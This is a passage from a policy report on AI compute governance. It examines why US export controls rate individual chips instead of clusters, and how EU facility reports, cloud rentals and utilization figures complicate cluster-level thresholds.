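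**Link speeds.** Pilz and colleagues considered defining a supercomputer by what it could do, wherever its chips were, but chose a single campus as the boundary, partly because public reports almost never describe the network. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometers apart, but warns that they "may or may not be networked together". Neither dataset therefore shows where a cluster would end under a rule based on link speed.

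**Ownership and customers.** A photograph of a building doesn't identify the owner of the chips inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with about 123,000 H100-equivalents that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. The owner also may not be the user. SpaceX's AI business owns the chips at Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of them. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with its owner.

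A count of chips inside China would miss the compute that Chinese companies access remotely abroad, which is large enough to distort country totals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, says Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's estimated capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like customer checks to learn how China is using compute.

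Thermal images can help show that a site is running, but not whether it is training a model, answering requests or recommending products. Power use is also an imperfect guide to activity. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### Facility reports in the European Union

Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand must already report to a European database every year, though for energy policy rather than AI governance. They report, among other things, each site's location, owner, operator and IT power demand, and the energy used by the whole site and by its computers. The public can see totals for each country and for the EU, but data on individual sites are confidential.

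Europe's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is low enough to include fairly small AI clusters. An eight-chip H100 or H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so with 14 percent added for other equipment, 500 kilowatts supports about 340 chips. That is less than half the number needed to reach the US threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. But 25 eight-chip Blackwell Ultra servers would reach the US threshold at roughly 430 kilowatts, so a site with only those servers would not have to report in Europe.

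These reports would remove one of the largest uncertainties in Epoch AI's method, because the regulator would know the IT power directly. They would also show how heavily a site runs. For example, if the computers at a site with 100 megawatts of IT power used 613 gigawatt-hours in a year, their average load would be 70 percent.

But the regulation does not require operators to report the number and model of AI chips. At the ratios of computing capacity to power for Horinger and Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site could have from 48,000 to 118,000 H100-equivalents. An inventory of AI chips would largely resolve this uncertainty. A rule on networked clusters or customers would also require information about links and tenants.

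Annual reports also arrive late. Operators file by May 15 for the previous calendar year, so a cluster that started running in January 2026 might not appear until May 2027, when it could already have finished several training runs.

### Peak capacity, delivered performance and training compute

Even a perfect chip count gives only a cluster's theoretical maximum output. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024, and utilization can be much lower for poorly optimized work. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s do as much work as about 27,000 at 15 percent. Better software can raise a cluster's output without any purchase or construction that an observer could detect.

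Chips also differ in the share of their peak speed that they deliver in practice. Pilz and colleagues point out that AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but that SemiAnalysis found it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. For running models, they recommend tracking memory bandwidth separately. This measure has limits because some newer chips, such as Groq's, keep data in fast memory on the processor and do not use external memory in the same way.

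Measuring delivered performance as well as peak capacity would reveal poor links and weak software, which a sum of TPP ignores. An inspector could run a standard training task across a cluster and measure the result, or calculate utilization from the operator's logs. However, an operator who wanted to stay below a limit could easily run the test badly, and the result would go out of date with the next software improvement. The peak rate is harder to manipulate and still gives an upper bound on delivered performance.

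Capacity is an even weaker guide to how much compute went into a particular model. At its August capacity and 40 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 32 hours. An outside observer can't tell whether a developer used the site for one large training run, many small experiments, or serving customers' requests.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models have typically been too high. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has the logs, so its figures should be better than outside estimates, but an auditor would need access to those logs to confirm them.

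backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, not all of them, so the most capable may have used more. The concern is still reasonable for thresholds set near 10^26. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization could reach half that total in about five months, and it would need only around 15 megawatts, well below the size at which Epoch AI's outside estimates become reasonably complete.

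## Why have regulators relied mainly on chip specifications?

A seller can look up a chip's rating before shipping it, but a cluster's capacity depends on facts that perhaps only the operator knows. This difference probably explains much of the preference for chip specifications, though mostly analysts and exporters have made that argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave other reasons when it defended its controls, and some choices stem from the limits of its legal authority rather than from practicality.

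### The reasons BIS has given

The fullest record is the October 2023 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied to 43 comments covering 78 topics. In BIS's summaries of the comments, nobody proposed replacing the chip thresholds with a cluster threshold, and BIS did not compare the two approaches.

BIS said it controls chips because they are "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations need but China does not manufacture. It also wanted a metric that was easy to calculate. The original 2022 entry multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second, and a commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS considered publishing a guide, as it had for the older computer rating APP, but instead rewrote the entry and introduced TPP. BIS also argued that narrow controls allow more civilian trade than restrictions on a whole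 country would.

These are good reasons to control chips, but they don't explain why BIS rated chips individually instead of counting them. A limit of 1,000 H100s per buyer would also restrict a gateway item and require only simple arithmetic. The gateway argument also weakens as Chinese production grows, and BIS acknowledged that it might grow when it promised to monitor Chinese suppliers.

BIS was often worried about clusters even when it wrote rules about chips. It extended the controls to the weaker chips in paragraph 3A090.b because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor", presumably one that could afford many of these chips, could use them to train large AI systems.

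The closest thing to a debate over metrics concerned the supercomputer rule. One commenter called it a moving target because a Chinese installation could be below the limit when an exporter shipped to it, and the operator could then quietly upgrade it with other companies' equipment. To be safe, an exporter might need a statement from every computer installation in China, regardless of size, for every transaction. Another commenter complained that the rule could block the sale of a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer.

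BIS replied that exporters had to evaluate only the information that reached them in the normal course of business, and look further if something seemed wrong. It also promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, so that sellers would know whom to avoid. The practical problems with system-level tests are therefore documented, but BIS did not consider them serious enough to drop its existing test.

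### Export law starts with a shipment

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a license when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item. The requirement can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. A chip already has its specification at the time of the transaction, but the cluster it will join may not exist yet, and the operator may assemble that cluster over several years from several sellers' goods.

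Analysts often treat export controls' focus on discrete items that can be shipped as the main reason for chip-level rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that rented computing strains a system built around such items.

The record only partly supports this explanation. The law applies only when there is an export or a transfer, but it does not stop BIS from making the license depend on the system the item will join. BIS rated whole computers for decades before it rated AI chips, and it has since written rules on supercomputers and data centers.

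The legal form of such tests makes them harder to apply, because whether a license is required depends on what each seller knows. Suppose three distributors each sell 300 H100s to an overseas operator, which plans to rent all 900 to a developer in Shanghai. Together the chips have 14.2 million aggregate TPP, above the November 2026 threshold. A distributor that knows the whole plan needs a license for its first shipment. A distributor that has done its due diligence and knows only about its own 300 chips, with 4.7 million aggregate TPP, may have no reason to apply for one.

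### Is cloud computing an export?

In January 2009, in response to a request for advice on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any hardware, software or technology to the customer. If a foreign customer used the service to produce data and then exported the data, the provider was not the exporter. Providers also generally did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

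However, an American provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

The 2009 opinion also dealt with an early conflict between rules for individual machines and systems that pool them. Companies could ship some computers under a license exception if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, even remotely. The company asking for advice pointed out that cloud software sends work to whichever machine is available, so nobody could tell whether a particular user had reached a restricted computer. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical in such cases and said it did not apply, so an operator could escape a restriction on its machines by pooling them.

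Later opinions extended this reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2011 that cloud providers did not need export licenses for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. Because nobody exported the software, foreign governments could use certain encryption programs on US servers without a license, even if sending them a copy would have required one.

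Other US laws cover services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a cloud provider with a customer in Iran could violate Treasury Department sanctions without exporting any software. But the United States has no comparable general ban on services to China, so the 2009 opinion mattered much more for China.

By 2023, a commenter had warned BIS that Chinese users could avoid the supercomputer controls by running their work on machines in other countries. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies to suggest regulations, including customer checks.

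The November 2026 rule still does not define renting out computing power as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers of the chips. The table compares how the rule and the 2009 opinion apply to a customer headquartered in China that rents listed chips for AI training.

| Service | Under the 2009 opinion | Since November 19, 2026 |
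|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States | No license for the service | No change |
| Chips in Japan, up to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | No license for the service | No change |
| Chips in Japan, above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | No license for the service | License for the chips |
| Any chips, if an American provider knows the service will directly assist missile work in China | License for the service | No change |

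The least certain part of the new position is BIS's view that a change of customers can count as a transfer of chips that are already installed. In its 2023 replies, BIS said that sending a machine out for repair could count as a transfer, but that a repair at the owner's site did not if the owner kept possession and control. A cloud operator also keeps possession and control of its chips, so it could cite that reply against the new position. BIS could answer that a new customer changes what the chips are used for, while an on-site repair does not.

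Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export control law to cloud services. The House had passed it by February 2026. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought restricting access to overseas data centers was "quite doable" under the existing approach, because BIS can attach conditions to chip exports. They thought restricting access to data centers in the United States was legally harder. The November rule also distinguishes between overseas and U.S. data centers.

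### Clusters inside the United States

A company that buys chips in Texas and installs them in Ohio exports nothing, no matter how large its cluster is. BIS therefore could not use its ordinary licensing powers to make American companies report their clusters. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require those reports instead.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information about whether American industry can meet the needs of national defense. BIS already used this power to survey defense suppliers. The argument for also surveying AI companies was that the military might come to depend on their models, so the government needed to know what the industry could produce and how secure it was.

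Section 705 gives the government less authority than the power to license exports. It lets the government ask how large a cluster is, but not limit its size or forbid its construction. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with tens of thousands of AI chips, though the risk of prison might concern its executives.

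BIS never put its reporting rule into force, so no court had to decide whether the act allowed it to require regular reporting on AI clusters. The need for a separate law helps explain why the United States has export rules on chips but no national register of clusters.

### What a laboratory can check

A chip's specifications can be tested, and the January 2026 policy on exports to China relies on this. The policy requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of the H200 and similar chips before export (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Engineers can run standard calculations at each bit length and measure how fast the chip reads its memory. Measured speeds usually fall somewhat below the theoretical peak, so these tests are better at catching a chip that exceeds its declared rating than at confirming the exact figure.

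Verification may not be the only reason to send the chips through an American laboratory instead of directly from Taiwan to China. Tang and Tran report that this route also allows the United States to collect a 25 percent tariff.

The same policy also requires exporters to disclose prospective remote users and recipients to prevent unauthorized remote access, and no laboratory can check these conditions. Tang and Tran expect them to be difficult to audit once the chips are in China, where the buyer can redirect the chips or hide the real user behind a shell company. A test before shipment measures the chip's speed but can't show what the buyer later connects it to.

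Another advantage of chip-level rules is that only a few companies can make and package advanced chips. BIS uses this in its rules for chip factories. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are data center chips in paragraph 3A090.a unless the manufacturer or packager can overcome the presumption. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome it for some chip designers. Clusters have no equivalent bottleneck, because anyone with enough chips and networking equipment can build one.

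Cluster thresholds are also easier to avoid by dividing the work. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted noted that if a customer can split a sensitive workload across about ten clusters, regulators may have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower. A tenth of the November 2026 threshold would be 1,200,000 aggregate TPP, or about 76 H100s. That is only ten standard servers, so the rule would start to affect universities and startups. Providers would also have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts to find customers acting together, and so collect more information about lawful users. Other experts in the group thought thresholds for the most advanced work could remain high enough to spare routine customers.

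### Does BIS have the staff?

Analysts also infer that regulators relied on chip specifications partly because their enforcement capacity was limited. Congress appropriated $191 million for all of BIS's work in fiscal year 2024, including licensing. Harithas estimated that a single country would have spent more than six times that amount to use its standard allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule.

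The newer rules need more information than a chip's data sheet contains. Tang and Tran question whether intelligence agencies might be better placed than BIS to provide it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for the new restrictions on Southeast Asia and Brazil. It also asks how much of the smuggling problem new license requirements can solve, compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

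But a shortage of staff is not always a reason to prefer chip thresholds, because a high cluster threshold could take fewer people to enforce than a low chip threshold. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal on models and clusters. Chip rules apply to sales around the world, and smugglers have still moved large numbers of chips to China. A cluster threshold takes more work to enforce when it is low or depends on who the customers are, and both are true of the November 2026 rule.

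### Experience, industry and elections

BIS had already seen clusters of ordinary computers undermine its older computer ratings, CTP and APP. In its 2023 replies to commenters, BIS did not say that it chose chip thresholds to avoid the same problem, though that would be a reasonable guess. When a commenter asked how APP related to the chip limits, BIS answered that they applied to different products, and it kept both.

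The supercomputer definition is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. BIS introduced it alongside the first AI chip thresholds in 2022, and later explained that a typical supercomputer used "a high-speed interconnect such as Infiniband or Ethernet". BIS's guidance on APP had counted servers connected by those standard networks separately. If BIS had given up on controlling ordinary clusters, it is unlikely to have written a definition that included them. Experience probably had more influence on the form of TPP, which, like APP, reduces a product's peak speed to a single number.

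Industry opposition partly explains the outcome. BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from companies and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. But companies had also objected to the chip controls. Commenters on the 2022 rule called it too complex for most businesses to understand and warned that foreign suppliers would replace American ones. BIS simplified the thresholds but also extended them to more chips. Opposition from allied governments may explain why the two rules fared differently, since the AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations directly restricted many friendly states, while the 2022 controls were aimed mainly at China.

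The change of administration in January 2025 ended the cluster reporting plan and, a few months later, the country allocations. Both were vulnerable because they came late. BIS took more than ten months after the 2023 order to propose its reporting rule, and published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office. By then, the chip controls had been in force for more than two years. BIS had introduced them through interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments.

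The Trump administration accepted some system-level tests. In 2026 it limited H200 exports to a share of US sales and then adopted the threshold for data centers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the data center rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. That purpose does not explain the timing, because BIS had acknowledged the same gap three years earlier. Political pressure over chips reaching China probably had more influence on when BIS acted.

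### Chip-level or mixed?

Chip thresholds have not been especially stable. The first version lasted 13 months, from October 2022 to November 2023. BIS tightened the limits after learning that chips outside them offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In contrast, it had usually raised its older limits on computers because ordinary products had caught up with them. The January 2026 policy also added new chip ceilings, for a different purpose.

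US regulators have also kept adding system-level tests alongside the chip thresholds. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) introduced an approval process for whole data centers to make exports to trusted operators in certain countries faster and more predictable. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants had to explain their network architecture and describe their plans for security, activity logs and keeping out prohibited suppliers. US agencies would also consider assurances from the host government. The process evaluates a system in detail, and the applicant does much of the work.

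The table lists the main system-level tests since 2022.

| Introduced | What the test considers | Limited to listed chips? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A supercomputer's peak capacity within a set volume | No | In force |
| October 2023 | Capacity of a networked cluster in the United States | No | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| October 2024 | Security and operation of a data center abroad | No, it also covers other controlled equipment | BIS revised the process in January 2025 |
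| January 2025 | Aggregate TPP for a country or buyer | Yes | BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Exports to China as a share of US sales | Yes | In force |
| November 2026 | Aggregate TPP that a data center supplies to certain companies | Yes | In force |

The current rules combine chip specifications with broader measures. A license can depend on how many chips a manufacturer has sold to China, or on how much computing power a data center supplies to its Chinese customers. But chip specifications still take priority, because both tests apply only to chips that BIS already lists by their individual performance.

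The supercomputer rule is the main exception. It may be the only one of these tests that applies to a Chinese buyer that builds a cluster from AI chips just below the thresholds.
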